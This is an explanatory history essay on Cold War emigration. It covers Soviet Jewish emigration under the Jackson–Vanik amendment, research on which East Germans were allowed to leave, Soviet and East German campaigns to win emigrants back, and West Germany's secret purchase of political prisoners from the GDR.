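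Jackson did not withdraw his amendment. In Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Jackson to Stand Firm on Amendment Despite Brezhnev*, he says people had wrongly "assumed that the tax is the only problem". Congress passed the amendment in December 1974, with a clause letting the president waive the restrictions from year to year. In the table below, the figures up to 1975 come from a document in the Reagan Library and the later ones from Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations*.

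| Year | Jews leaving the Soviet Union | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,000 | |
| 1971 | 14,300 | Brezhnev relaxes limits |
| 1972 | 31,300 | Education tax (August) |
| 1973 | 34,800 | Collection of the tax stops (spring) |
| 1974 | 20,200 | Congress passes Jackson–Vanik (December) |
| 1975 | 13,209 | |
| 1977 | 16,736 | |
| 1979 | 51,320 | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan (December) |
| 1980 | Under 22,000 | |
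| 1982 | 2,688 | |
| 1984 | 896 | |
| 1987 | 7,250 (to early December) | Reagan and Gorbachev meet in Washington |

Emigration rose in the year of the tax and fell by 62% between 1973 and 1975. Much of the fall came before the amendment became law, though Soviet leaders could anticipate it. Supporters credit the amendment with the release of tens of thousands of people, and emigration did peak in 1979 while it was in force. But it was also in force in 1984, when fewer than 900 people left, so something else must have caused most of the swings. The usual explanation is relations between Washington and Moscow. This fits the 1980s fairly well, but emigration rose in the late 1970s, when relations were worsening.

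The Soviet government told Nixon that it had approved 95.5% of the people who asked to go to Israel in 1972. That rate leaves out people whose applications the visa office would not accept and people who were afraid to apply. The KGB's own figures suggest that the second group was large. Between 1970 and 1972, 198 of every 1,000 Jews in Lithuania left, while in Moscow only six in 1,000 applied. Applicants had to tell their workplace that they were applying, and colleagues discussed their case at a meeting. These meetings were more humiliating in Russia than in Lithuania.

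### Which East Germans got permission?

East German files allow a comparison between people who got permission to leave and those who did not. For a 2023 study in *International Organization*, researchers used a list of 27,856 files in East Berlin's civilian archive that were open at some point between 1980 and 1989. They drew 600 at random, in proportions that matched each year's applications and decisions, and 540 of these were applications to emigrate. West Germany would admit all the applicants, so the outcome depended almost entirely on the GDR.

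The researchers counted an application as approved only if officials formally approved it. They counted a withdrawn application as a refusal. They did the same with any application still open in November 1989, because officials often left a file open instead of saying no. By this standard, 29% of first applications succeeded. The researchers measured opposition using the state's own record of what each person had done. They counted joining an opposition group, protesting, contacting a Western embassy, politician or journalist, leaving a job or the party for political reasons, and complaining to officials about the system, but not grumbling in private.

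Active opposition to the regime raised an applicant's chance of being allowed to leave by about 12 percentage points, or roughly half. The most threatening kinds, such as protest and contact with Western organisations, raised it by 20 points. The effect of active opposition was nearly three times as large for fourth or later applications as for first ones. The authorities put 59% of first-time applicants under surveillance or in prison for applying, and active opposition raised that risk by 15.5 points.

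East Germany punished people who applied to leave, then let some of them go. The study explains this using Hirschman's point that a government may be glad to see its critics leave. But if it openly rewards opposition with an exit visa, people who merely want to move will start to act like opponents, so it has to find out who is serious. East German officials first pressed applicants to withdraw, often promising them a better flat or job. Those who persisted might lose their jobs, have to take manual work, or go to prison. Anyone who still kept applying was likely to go on causing trouble at home, so the state was better off letting them leave.

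In the rule for deciding to leave, the promise of a flat reduces the gain *G* from moving, and the penalties raise the cost *C*. Someone who still wants to leave probably has a high *V*, a strong preference for the other regime. The study found that applicants who gave economic reasons were less likely to get permission, which fits the rule because they were the ones a better flat might satisfy.

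Secret instructions support this account. In 1976 the interior minister said privately that the GDR should let out hostile people who persistently asked to leave. An order of 1977 told officials to consider whether an applicant's motives were genuine, what attempts to discipline him had achieved, and how other would-be emigrants might react. Erich Mielke, head of the *Stasi*, the East German secret police, had a simpler reason for releasing political prisoners. He told colleagues that they were "eating our food" and that he had to "think economically". West Germany was also paying for the release of some of them.

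The sample is limited to East Berlin, the capital, where opposition was most visible to foreigners, and officials in a country town may have decided differently. Some of the estimates rest on very few people. About 7% of first applicants (roughly 38 people) were over sixty, and just over 5% (roughly 27) were professionals. The measure of opposition is also ambiguous, because many applicants worked out what impressed officials and staged acts of defiance. Some of the people the study counts as opponents may have mainly wanted to join their families, which was the most common reason applicants gave and appeared in 59% of first applications.

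Other communist governments used emigration to get rid of opponents. The Wende Museum's *The Crossroads of Détente* describes Soviet authorities giving visas to the most troublesome Jewish activists. During the Mariel boatlift of 1980, Cuba let out several thousand current and former political prisoners and about 10,000 people who had occupied the Peruvian embassy, while mobs beat people who applied to leave and pelted them with eggs.

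Soviet officials did not apply the policy consistently. The nuclear physicist Sergei Polikanov protested in 1977 when they would not let his family join him for a research year in Geneva. They sent colleagues to reason with him, including Bruno Pontecorvo, who had defected to the Soviet Union in 1950. The Communist Party then expelled him, and his institute broke up his department. In July 1978 he joined the Moscow Helsinki Group, which monitored Soviet compliance with the human rights promises of 1975, and by October he and his family had left the country. That same July, the visa office refused the poet Victor Nekipelov, another member of the group, on "security grounds", though he had no scientific knowledge to take with him.

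### The wave of 1984

In 1983 the GDR was close to bankruptcy. It accepted two West German loans of one billion marks each, on conditions that included easier emigration. The Soviet Union was also pressing it to make humanitarian concessions. That September the GDR gave citizens with relatives abroad a legal right to apply to leave. Applications rose from about 10,300 a year to 57,600 in 1984. The government hoped to end the demand to leave by getting rid of criminals and malcontents all at once.

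*Emigration Policy Under Authoritarianism and Incentives to Break the Law*, a research brief from CDDRL at Stanford University, summarises Hans Lueders's study of whether this worked. Lueders calculates that 74,000 people left in 1984, compared with an average of 32,800 a year before the reform. West German records give a much lower total for 1984, 40,974, but also show a steep rise. Using the GDR's crime database, Lueders compared how crime changed after the wave in counties that lost an above-average share of their people that year and in counties that lost a smaller share.

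Ordinary crime fell by about 9% in the high-emigration counties relative to the others. Attempts to cross the border illegally fell by about 15% in 1985 but rose sharply from 1987. Over the whole period after the wave, they were more than 200% higher than the comparison would predict. Petitions about exit visas also rose by about half in these counties. Lueders concludes that people left behind had learned from their neighbours that defiance worked, and that they had more friends and relatives in the West to join. An internal government report had estimated that each approved exit produced one or two new applicants.

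The fall in ordinary crime is the weaker result because it disappears when Lueders measures crime per head. Those counties may have had fewer people left to commit crimes. The rise in border crossings is more convincing because successful escapes rose too, from an average of 3,450 a year before the wave to 5,550 after it. Stricter policing could have explained a rise in arrests alone. Emigration may still have partly achieved what the government wanted, since other research finds that places with more emigration in the 1980s had smaller protests in 1989.

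### Job openings in the West, arrests in the East

People who did not oppose the regime also wanted to leave. In *Economic Opportunities, Emigration and Exit Prisoners*, Horz and Marbach (2020) examined people whom the GDR jailed for trying to cross the border illegally. They rebuilt the state's prisoner database, sorted the prisoners into 38 occupational groups, and compared arrests in each group with West German vacancies in the same occupations one quarter earlier. Comparing occupations matters because a political crisis would affect locksmiths and cooks alike, whereas a shortage of locksmiths in West Germany should mainly tempt locksmiths.

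More job vacancies in the West led to more arrests in the same occupations in the East. The study's *Supplementary Materials* show that an occupation had three to six more arrests per quarter when its vacancies were in the top 25 percent, compared with an average of fewer than nine. Locksmiths and mechanics had the most arrests, about 80 a quarter, while builders had 58 and the health professions had six. Most of the alternative calculations give similar results, but one that limits the influence of extreme values shows no effect, so a few large trades may account for much of the result.

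Arrests could rise because more people tried to leave or because guards tried harder to stop them, and the paper's mathematical model predicts both. There is some evidence that guards tried harder, since the share of leavers who ended up in prison instead of in West Germany also tended to rise as vacancies increased. The mechanics in these figures were in prison because they had tried to leave, whatever they thought of socialism. The state kept workers whom West German firms wanted while it released people who had openly attacked it.

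### Pensioners and doctors

Pensioners help separate the GDR's wish to keep labour from its wish to protect its prestige. When a working engineer left, the state lost her work and some of its reputation. A retired engineer's departure took away no labour, but it could still embarrass a government that claimed to have built the better Germany.

On 9 September 1964 the GDR decided to let pensioners visit relatives in the West for up to four weeks a year. Almost a quarter of a million travelled to West Berlin in the first two months, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Freedom of travel for East German pensioners* (1964). The Berlin Wall's *Travel permits for East German pensioners* reports that only about one in a thousand stayed there, and that the authorities saw little risk because the economy had little need of old people.

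The GDR also let pensioners emigrate. Time's *East Germany* reported that 70,000 old and sick people had left with permission since the Wall went up, saving the state nearly $45 million in pensions and medical care, or about $640 per person. Deutschlandmuseum doubts that money was the motive for letting pensioners visit the West, because East German pensions were low and few people would want to leave their children behind. It is probably right about visits, since a pensioner who came home after four weeks still drew a pension, but permanent departures did save money.

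Twenty years later officials were still making the same distinction. In the Berlin sample, just over 60% of applicants above the age of sixty got permission at their first attempt, compared with about a quarter of younger applicants. Older applicants were also much less likely to face punishment for applying. A professional's chance of approval was less than half that of an unemployed person, and officials refused doctors and nurses on the grounds that patients needed them. Professionals also suffered less punishment, presumably because the state needed them at work. According to The Forward, the Soviet authorities likewise encouraged retired people to leave, and so avoided paying their pensions.

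The GDR gave labour and cost more weight than appearances when deciding who could leave. The departures were less embarrassing than those before 1961, though, because the pensioners left in an orderly way, with permits, and the government could describe their departure as a humane concession to families.

West Germany paid for the East German pensioners who moved there. Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Bonn to Pay Benefits to Israel Residents Insured in East Germany* notes that it had long given its residents the old-age pensions they had earned by working in what later became East Germany. It therefore took in tens of thousands of people who would never work there and would cost it money for the rest of their lives. A wish for labour cannot explain this, but West Germany's claim to speak for all Germans can, because a government that called East Germans its own citizens could hardly turn away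 the old ones. However, most of these pensioners also had children or siblings who voted in West Germany, and the pensioners were few compared with its population. Honouring its promise to those who arrived was also different from competing to attract them.

### Autumn 1989

The GDR's exit controls depended on its allies, because East Germans could travel to some other communist countries, which stopped them from continuing to the West. In September 1989 Hungary let East Germans cross its border into Austria, and thousands left. Others crowded into West German embassies. Inside the GDR, demonstrators demanded the right to travel, and the government could no longer grant exit to a few determined people while refusing everyone else.

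In October the East German Politburo promised a law giving all citizens a passport and the right to travel, whether or not they had relatives abroad, NZPA-Reuter's *E. Germans to be allowed to travel freely* reported. On 9 November the government went further and announced temporary rules that let anyone apply for a private trip without giving a reason and promised permission at short notice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Text of New Travel Rules*. But people still had to apply, and the leaders expected the paperwork to slow them down.

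That evening a party spokesman, Günter Schabowski, told reporters that the rules took effect immediately. Crowds went to the Berlin crossings believing they could walk through. At one crossing, the commander's superiors told him to pick out the most aggressive people, let them through and stamp their papers so that they could not come back. The state had followed the same policy for the previous thirteen years, but this crowd was too large to sort, and before midnight the guards gave up and opened the gates. In 1989, 343,854 people moved to West Germany, and another 238,384 followed in 1990.

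## How did the East try to attract people and win emigrants back?

Communist governments also tried to attract people from the West, and they could present each person who came or returned as evidence that life was better under socialism. In March 1955 a new committee in East Berlin began asking Soviet citizens in the West to come home. In most years of the mid-1950s, more than 70,000 people moved from West Germany to the GDR.

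### The committee in East Berlin

The Committee for Return to the Homeland worked from an office at the back door of the Soviet embassy. Its chairman was a Soviet general, Nikolai Mikhailov, and its members described themselves as volunteers who had once been refugees too. *One-Way Ticket* (Roberts and Cipko, 2008) reproduces the committee's first appeal, which told refugees that nobody abroad needed them and that stories of forced labour awaiting them at home were lies. The appeal said that even men who had fought for Germany could come back: "Return, and the Homeland will receive you!"

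Refugees had good reason to hesitate to return, since the Soviet authorities had put hundreds of thousands of earlier returnees to forced labour. On 17 September 1955 the Soviet government issued an amnesty. It pardoned citizens abroad who had surrendered to the Germans or served in their army or police. To be pardoned, people who had led anti-Soviet organisations also had to show remorse or do something patriotic. Anyone who had committed serious wartime crimes but came back voluntarily would face at most five years' exile. The government also promised help finding work. Bulgaria, Hungary and Czechoslovakia had already issued amnesties, and Poland followed in 1956.

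The committee published a weekly newspaper, *For the Return to the Homeland*, in Russian and several other languages, and broadcast for ten hours a day. In Canada, a Soviet consular official named Alexei Selivanov told families that they could leave the Soviet Union again if they did not like it. Some young Canadians went with their parents because they believed him.

### Letters from home

Many emigrants found the committee's letters threatening because they came to addresses that strangers should not have known. Soviet officials had been collecting such addresses for years. Mikkonen (2014), in *Giving a lesson in history*, used archives in Tallinn and Moscow to describe how officials did this in Estonia. They traced Estonians in the West, found relatives who had stayed behind, and got those relatives to write. They also checked whether Soviet citizens travelling abroad had family or friends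 there to approach. By 1953 Soviet radio had broadcast 2,726 individual letters to Estonians abroad, but only 25 Estonians returned from outside the Soviet Union in 1952.

Roberts and Cipko believe that the committee also used the files the KGB kept on people who wrote abroad. Burglars may have supplied some addresses. A driver named Petro Karpatski confessed to stealing lists of refugees in West Germany, including data on 1,200 people from a camp office in Neu-Ulm. A Ukrainian émigré newspaper linked him to the committee, but the German police denied any connection.

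An Estonian woman sent her daughter in Vancouver an uncensored letter by diplomatic bag. She wrote that the authorities told every visa applicant to ask relatives abroad to come back, and warned her daughter not to come back under any circumstances. Other families used codes. One in Ukraine wrote to an uncle in Argentina that they were very well off, "like Kazio", who was the poorest man in the village and wore wooden shoes on bare feet in winter.

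### What did Moscow want?

The Soviet Union does not seem to have wanted emigrants back mainly as workers. In 1946 its embassy in Ottawa registered 1,628 Canadian residents as Soviet citizens, many of them from western Ukraine, and most of the new citizens promptly asked to go home. A Soviet diplomat recommended them, saying they would probably be good workers, but the authorities in Kyiv advised against taking them. Housing was short, and Soviet officials at that point preferred to keep pro-Soviet Ukrainians in Canada, where the nationalists would grow stronger without them.

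By 1955 Soviet leaders were more worried about their opponents. According to Alexander Yakovlev, a former Soviet official with access to closed archives, the head of the KGB had warned that former prisoners of war and forced labourers in the West could serve as troops against the Soviet Union. The fear had some basis, since the United States had plans for military units of escapees.

Poland's communist government gave its reasons for the return campaign in a secret decree of November 1955, which called for officials to paralyse exile organisations, discredit their leaders and separate ordinary emigrants from them. Mazurkiewicz concludes that Warsaw did not want anti-communist leaders back in large numbers, because they might have revived the opposition at home. Zalkalns (2014), in *Back to the Motherland*, finds that the KGB likewise hoped to destroy Latvian émigré society.

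In the spring of 1957 a man in London, Ontario, received a letter on the committee's stationery asking for information about other emigrants. A second letter blamed the first on enemy provocateurs, but added that the committee would appreciate reports on anti-Soviet organisations and on "particular immigrants". The Soviet ambassador called the published letter a forgery, and Canadian officials never settled the matter.

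Exile organisations were dangerous to communist governments largely because foreigners and citizens at home might believe what they said about communist rule. Breaking up these organisations could therefore help protect a government's legitimacy, even if the government was not seeking anyone's approval. Mikkonen calls Soviet work among Estonian emigrants a "battle for the legitimacy of Soviet rule in Estonia".

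### How many went back?

American officials called these returns "redefection". In 1956 the International Rescue Committee, an American refugee charity, sent a commission to Western Europe to investigate. Time's *1,158 Went Back* reports the commission's finding that 1,158 refugees returned to communist countries in the thirteen months to 31 January 1956. About 6,000 non-German Europeans escaped to the West in the same period, roughly five for each one who went back. The CIA's *The Return of Soviet Emigres to the USSR* (1987) gives a separate figure for the Soviet Union, and the other figures below come from Mazurkiewicz and from Roberts and Cipko.

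| Returnees | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Refugees, to all communist countries | January 1955 to January 1956 | 1,158 |
| Emigrants, to the Soviet Union | January 1955 to February 1956 | 245 |
| Residents of refugee camps in West Germany and Austria | Up to May 1956 | 333 |
| Emigrants in Argentina, to the Soviet Union | Up to April 1956 | About 800 |
| Emigrants in Canada, to the Soviet Union (identified by name) | 1955 to 1960 | More than 300 |
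| Emigrants in non-communist countries, to Poland | Mid-1950s campaign | About 7,000 |

The figure for Argentina is hard to reconcile with the CIA's. It comes from a pro-Soviet newspaper in Canada, which had reason to exaggerate, but the CIA may also have missed people who emigrated before the war. Mikkonen (2011), in *Mass Communications as a Vehicle to Lure Russian Émigrés Homeward*, agrees that the campaign largely failed in Europe but that many people returned from Latin America.

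The people who responded most readily were often not refugees from Soviet rule. Most of the Canadian returnees whom Roberts and Cipko traced had probably left eastern Poland for work before 1939, when the Soviet Union annexed the region. They knew Soviet life mainly from the films and newspapers at their Russian and Ukrainian clubs. Their decision to return was evidence that propaganda could make the Soviet system attractive to people who had never lived under it.

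The best-known returnee was Hugon Hanke, prime minister of the Polish government-in-exile in London, who went back to Warsaw in September 1955. He had been working for communist intelligence since 1952, so his return did not reflect a new view of the regime.

### The Golik family

In 1929 Boris Golik left a village in what was then Poland, and he later worked as a crane operator in Toronto. In the summer of 1956 he took his wife and two teenage children back with ten trunks, one of which held an outboard motor for fishing on the Dnipro. He cried when he saw how his relatives lived, which his daughter Nadia had never seen him do before. The chairman of the collective farm offered to help him build a house, but he found work in a locomotive factory instead. His wages lasted three weeks of each month, and the family sold things from the trunks to get through the fourth.

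Nadia asked the Canadian embassy in Moscow to help her leave. On her next visit to the city, KGB officers questioned her for six hours, tore the lining out of her suitcase and put her on a train home. Soviet officials now regarded the returnees as Soviet citizens, who needed exit visas to leave. She was living in Canada again by the early 1990s.

Roberts and Cipko interviewed many people who had returned to Canada, whose accounts may make the experience look worse than it was for those who stayed. Nadia remembered one man from Canada who settled happily in her father's village. But Mikkonen found that returnees from Latin America were also disappointed. A government confident that returnees would want to stay would also have had less reason to stop them leaving.

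### The Western response

The American government reacted strongly to the campaign, although it persuaded few emigrants to return. In April 1955 officials approved a programme of counter-propaganda and of more aid and better protection for refugees. Mazurkiewicz describes their work with the Assembly of Captive European Nations, an organisation of exiled politicians from nine countries. The Free Europe Committee, which also ran Radio Free Europe, funded the assembly. That October the Soviet Union asked the United Nations to help return refugees quickly and to prohibit propaganda against their home countries. The exiles lobbied against the proposal, which lost by 29 votes to 14.

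Polish exiles then turned the demand for repatriation against Moscow. Radio Free Europe broadcast the names and locations of Poles whom the Soviet Union was still holding, and asked why they could not go home. Some 224,000 citizens of pre-war Poland left the Soviet Union in the following years. Mazurkiewicz gives the exiles part of the credit. They embarrassed the Polish government, but it had already asked Moscow to return these people in May 1955, and most left only after a new Polish leader, Władysław Gomułka, negotiated an agreement.

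The exile politicians stood to gain from taking the campaign seriously. One of them, Stefan Korboński, proposed a "Marshall Plan" for emigrants that included more recognition for exiles like himself, and the Free Europe Committee increased its support. But he also wanted jobs, scholarships and social security for refugees, which addressed a real weakness.

Many refugees were still living in camps ten years after the war, despite the American Escapee Program. In 1955 Time reported that most of the first hundred or so people to go back had lost enthusiasm for the West during the two years that new escapees usually spent in a camp. One man in a Bavarian camp, who had deserted the Soviet army and fought for Germany, was persuaded more by his life in the West than by General Mikhailov. He expected to end up in a Soviet labour camp if he went home, but said, "It will not be any worse than what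 I have here." Exiled writers and professors also struggled to find suitable work. *Soviet Defectors in Germany after World War II* argues that some defectors also returned because Western democracy and American politicians had disappointed them.

### Friends abroad

In 1958 Moscow replaced Mikhailov, and by 1960 his newspaper had become *Voice of the Homeland*. Soviet officials now put less effort into bringing emigrants back and more into winning their goodwill. They sent films and artists abroad and invited well-known emigrants to visit. The Estonia Theatre in Tallinn commissioned an opera from the composer Eduard Tubin, who lived in Sweden.

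An emigrant who visited and spoke well of the country gave the Soviet government much of what it wanted from a returnee, without needing a job or a flat. The change of policy suggests that the government valued emigrants' good opinion more than their presence. It also had little choice, because so few were willing to come back.

### Moving to East Germany

Far more people moved to the GDR. The table shows internal East German figures from German History in Documents and Images.

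| Year | Moved from West to East Germany |
|---|---|
| 1953 | 32,201 |
| 1954 | 77,239 |
| 1955 | 72,928 |
| 1956 | 73,768 |
| 1957 | 77,927 |
| 1959 | 63,083 |
| 1961 | 33,703 |
| 1962 | 13,080 |

From 1951 to 1960 about 546,000 people moved east, roughly one for every four who left the GDR by its own count. These totals do not separate people who preferred the East German system from those who were rejoining relatives or going home after failing in the West. Many of those who moved were probably going home, since arrivals more than doubled in the year after the New Course of 1953.

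Some West Germans moved east for other reasons. Horst Kasner, a Protestant pastor, left Hamburg in 1954 to serve a church in Brandenburg, taking his baby daughter, the future chancellor Angela Merkel. Wolf Biermann, the teenage son of a Hamburg communist whom the Nazis had murdered, moved in 1953 out of political conviction.

The GDR had reasons to advertise such arrivals, who replaced some of the workers it was losing and helped it answer the charge that everyone wanted to leave. It also had reasons to distrust them. Someone who came back from a West German refugee camp might be working for Allied intelligence, and even someone who wasn't could tell the neighbours what West German shops sold. Even a convinced socialist could cause trouble. Biermann wrote songs criticising the party, and in 1976 the GDR took away his citizenship while he was on tour in West Germany.

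Arrivals in the GDR fell by more than 60% in the year after the Wall went up. People who moved east could no longer leave if they changed their minds, and fewer East Germans were reaching the West, so there were fewer recent emigrants to win back. The GDR had lost many citizens through the open border, but the same border had made it much easier to persuade people to come.

### The flights to Moscow

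For most of the following decades, Soviet officials refused emigrants who asked to return, and in 1976 they had instructions not to accept new applications. They changed this policy under Mikhail Gorbachev. Between late October 1986 and February 1987, the CIA counted 155 people going back, nearly all of whom had emigrated to the United States in the 1970s. Most had first applied to return years earlier.

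The Soviet authorities approved the applications in batches and had people travel in groups, which made the movement look larger. About fifty left New York on 29 December 1986, and would talk to reporters at the airport only with a representative of the Soviet airline present. In Moscow, officials took about twenty of them to a special press room. One family said it had received permission to return only after agreeing to a publicity tour. Another received prepared statements for its arrival and an instruction that one member throw her American passport on the floor. That family flew straight back to the United States.

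The CIA acknowledged in a then-secret report that the returnees' unhappiness was often real. Engineers and doctors had ended up in manual jobs, and many people missed their families. One man who blamed American crime had been shot in a street robbery. But more than 80,000 Soviet emigrants had come to the United States since 1970. Even if a thousand had applied to return, as Soviet spokesmen said, that would be only about one in eighty.

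Soviet visitors also approached famous artists, including the dancer Mikhail Baryshnikov, whom the Bolshoi Ballet's artistic director invited to perform. None of the artists had agreed to return by February 1987. The CIA thought Gorbachev wanted to win over intellectuals at home and discourage other citizens from leaving if he relaxed the limits on emigration. If so, he needed the returnees' testimony mainly for a Soviet audience.

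Several returnees said they already had flats waiting in Moscow, where people without connections often spent years on a waiting list. In the 1940s, Soviet officials had turned away willing workers from Canada partly because there was nowhere to house them. Now they gave flats to people whose work they hardly needed but whose complaints about America they could broadcast. The publicity required few flats, since there were only 155 returnees to house.

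## Why did West Germany buy political prisoners?

From 1963 to 1989, West Germany bought political prisoners out of East German jails, a trade Germans call the *Freikauf*, or "buying free". Soviet officials put returning emigrants in front of reporters, but West German officials usually refused to discuss the prisoners they bought. This secrecy suggests that the West German government did not mainly want to show that it was the better Germany, since the prisoners would have been excellent evidence for that.

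### From potash to cash

Families had occasionally bought prisoners out of East German jails in the 1950s. After the Berlin Wall went up, the Protestant church tried to free its own imprisoned workers. Gedenkbibliothek's *Freikauf politischer Häftlinge 1963-1989* (2003), an account of a lecture by the historian Johannes Raschka, describes the first deal as fifteen prisoners for three railway wagons of potash. By 1963 the churches had freed about a hundred people. They could not afford to continue for long, so they turned to the government in Bonn.

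Two lawyers, Wolfgang Vogel in East Berlin and Jürgen Stange in West Berlin, told Bonn in the spring of 1963 that the GDR would release more prisoners for money. Vogel also secretly collaborated with the Stasi. Rainer Barzel, the minister for all-German affairs, accepted the offer with Chancellor Adenauer's support. Wölbern recounts in *Der Häftlingsfreikauf aus der DDR* that by the end of the year the GDR had freed eight people for 205,000 Deutschmarks in cash.

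Historians disagree about who first proposed the trade. Wölbern argues that the GDR did, because it was short of foreign currency. He relies on a note by Vogel's Stasi contact, Heinz Volpert, which dates the church's first approach to Vogel to October 1963, after Bonn's first purchases. Koch, in *Die Rolle der Kirchen im deutsch-deutschen Häftlingsfreikauf*, prefers the memories of four participants, who date that approach to 1962, and suspects Volpert of altering the record. The Bundesarchiv's *Dokumente zur Deutschlandpolitik* gives Koch some support by showing that the GDR was not the only one with the idea. In December 1962 an association of former political prisoners suggested to Adenauer that he trade goods for prisoners, as the United States had done with Cuba, and in January 1963 Vogel told the Stasi that a businessman had offered such a deal.

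The two sides were soon bargaining over hundreds of people. On 9 July 1964 Bonn decided to offer goods worth 15 to 20 million DM, along with a suspected East German spy, for 650 prisoners. The GDR asked for 30 million DM for 750 people, then 34 million for 800. By 27 July Vogel had agreed to 32 million for 800, or 40,000 DM each.

### Lists, lawyers and buses

A law office that Bonn financed collected the names of political prisoners, often from their relatives. The ministry used these to list the prisoners it wanted released, and Stange passed the lists to Vogel. Volpert decided whom to release, considering how serious the offence was, how much of the sentence the prisoner had served, and whether a release would encourage others to try to leave. Once the two sides had agreed on the names, the Stasi told prosecutors to request parole, and the courts granted it.

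The Stasi gathered the prisoners at its jail in Karl-Marx-Stadt, now Chemnitz. They gave up their East German citizenship and boarded a West German company's buses to the reception camp at Giessen. *Political Prisoners for Sale* (Young and Smardz, 1983) describes a bus stopping at a deserted crossing, where the guards got off and a new driver attached West German number plates.

After 1963 Bonn paid mainly in goods, which it hoped would benefit ordinary East Germans. The Protestant church's welfare organisation delivered them through a channel it already used to support congregations in the East. But from 1968 the GDR's foreign trade officials converted the goods into hard currency. From 1974 almost all the proceeds went into one bank account, and the finance ministry used nearly 77% of that money to balance the country's international payments.

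Rocco Schettler and Enrico Seewald were among the prisoners Bonn bought. As teenagers, they distributed more than 400 leaflets around Karl-Marx-Stadt calling for free speech and other rights. In July 1982 a court sentenced one to four and a half years in prison and the other to five for "anti-state agitation". According to the Stasi Records Archive's *and this was a reason for imprisonment*, they had served nearly half their sentences when West Germany paid for their release. The GDR then banned them from returning.

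### What a prisoner cost

At first the standard price was 40,000 DM a prisoner. By the end of 1969 Bonn was also paying 10,000 DM for someone who had served a full sentence and could then go west, 20,000 for someone with under three months left, and 80,000 for someone with an especially long sentence. In the 1970s it sometimes paid up to 200,000. To avoid arguments, the two sides eventually settled on a flat rate of 95,847 DM, which Raschka dates to 1977.

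The table uses the yearly figures from Wölbern's *Der Freikauf politischer Häftlinge aus der DDR von 1962/63 bis 1990* (2008). The last column shows each year's payments divided by the number of prisoners.

| Year | Prisoners bought | Family reunifications | Payments (million DM) | Payments per prisoner (DM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 884 | – | 37.9 | 42,900 |
| 1969 | 880 | 408 | 44.9 | 51,000 |
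| 1974 | 1,053 | 2,450 | 88.1 | 83,700 |
| 1977 | 1,475 | 2,886 | 144.0 | 97,600 |
| 1984 | 2,236 | 29,626 | 388.0 | 173,500 |
| 1989 | 1,775 | 69,447 | 267.9 | 150,900 |
| Total, 1964–1990 | 33,755 | 215,019 | 3,436.8 | 101,800 |

The average of 101,800 DM overstates the price per prisoner, because the payments also covered exit permits for people joining their families. If Bonn paid the flat rate for every prisoner from 1977 onwards, prisoners account for 1.86 billion of the 2.56 billion DM it paid between 1977 and 1989. That leaves about 700 million DM for 196,000 family cases, or roughly 3,500 DM each. On this assumption, and ignoring any family payments before 1977, the average price per prisoner was about 85,000 DM.

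The total of 33,755 prisoners also needs correcting. The yearly figures add up to 31,668, and the difference, 2,087, is exactly the number of prisoners who went west under an East German amnesty in 1972. Wölbern's table lists these prisoners in a note, separately from those Bonn bought that year.

### Did West Germany buy another 250,000 people?

The World's *During the Cold War, buying people from East Germany was common practice* (2014) quotes a journalist who says that the GDR sold about 33,700 prisoners and "an additional 250,000 people". Walled-In Berlin's *Human Trafficking Called Haeftlingsfreikauf* (2017) attributes nearly the same figures to the historian Andreas Apelt and describes the 250,000 as the prisoners' relatives. But the prisoners and the family cases together come to 248,774, so the 250,000 probably includes the prisoners, which would mean that both accounts count them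 twice.

Other estimates are far lower. The sociologist Steven Pfaff estimated that about 5% of successful emigrations involved a ransom, and researchers found payments mentioned in about 2% of the East Berlin applications they sampled from the 1980s. The 2% counts files in which a local official recorded a payment, but local officials may often not have known about one because Bonn and the Stasi negotiated in secret. Pfaff's figure seems low, since the prisoners alone were equal to about 8% of the 382,000 people who moved west with permission between 1962 and 1988. It is more plausible if his total includes the mass departures of 1989.

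The 215,019 figure counts people whose emigration fell under Bonn's programme, but the GDR may not have set a price for each of them. The 700 million DM could be a small charge for everyone or a large one for a few. If Bonn paid for only one family case in twenty, each would have cost about 71,000 DM, not far below the price of a prisoner.

### What each side wanted

The GDR's first motive for selling prisoners was money. Getting rid of opponents became important later. In the 1960s the GDR refused to let some of the prisoners it sold go west, and it released nearly 2,100 of the first 4,800 or so to their old homes in East Germany. Many did not know that anyone had paid for them, or therefore that they might have had a choice. After the two German states signed a treaty in 1972, all the prisoners Bonn bought could leave. By 1987 the Stasi chief, Erich Mielke, was calling such prisoners "parasites"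 whom the GDR did not need.

The GDR still valued some political prisoners as workers. *The price of freedom* (Fürstenau, 2012) describes the case of Renate Werwigk, a doctor who had served a sentence for trying to escape. Vogel told her she had no hope of leaving legally. She tried to escape again and went back to prison. In 1968 the GDR exchanged her for one of its spies and 100,000 DM.

West Germany also paid for the 2,100 people who stayed in the East, which suggests it had motives other than gaining workers and residents or displaying people who had chosen the West. It wanted the GDR to let prisoners choose where to go, but it kept paying even before the GDR agreed. Intelligence was a motive in a few cases, since some of the prisoners had been West German agents. In April 1964 Bonn's first priority was a group of 150 students, many of whom had lived in the West, who had been jailed for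 helping people escape.

In *Ransom for Political Prisoners* (Heims, 2009), Hans Otto Bräutigam, who headed West Germany's mission in East Berlin from 1982 to 1989, recalled once asking Egon Franke, the minister responsible from 1969 to 1982, about the ransoms. Franke answered angrily that he had spent six years in Nazi prisons and a concentration camp, and that nobody had bought prisoners out then. Bräutigam also said that giving up a common citizenship for all Germans would have been a grave mistake. A government that regarded East Germans as its own citizens had a stronger duty to free them than a foreign government would.

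### Why Bonn kept quiet

The GDR insisted on secrecy from the start and threatened to stop the releases if Bonn made them public. It did not want its own citizens to learn that it was selling people. In July 1964 Ludwig Rehlinger, the official organising the purchases in Bonn, proposed hiding the reason for the releases from the press and even from the prisoners. The West German government persuaded newspapers there to print very little about the releases.

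Bonn had its own reasons for discretion. It did not recognise the GDR as a state, so from 1965 Stange formally represented the churches. It also did not want to look as if it was trading in people or giving in to blackmail. Amnesty International objected in principle to any conditions on the release of political prisoners.

These reasons suggest that Bonn's silence was not purely humanitarian, but Bonn still gave up a great deal of propaganda. Few stories could have damaged the GDR more than the sale of its own citizens to a capitalist country. However, if Bonn had publicised the trade, it would probably have lost the chance to free more prisoners. Its decision to put the prisoners ahead of propaganda is the best evidence that its humanitarian motive was real.

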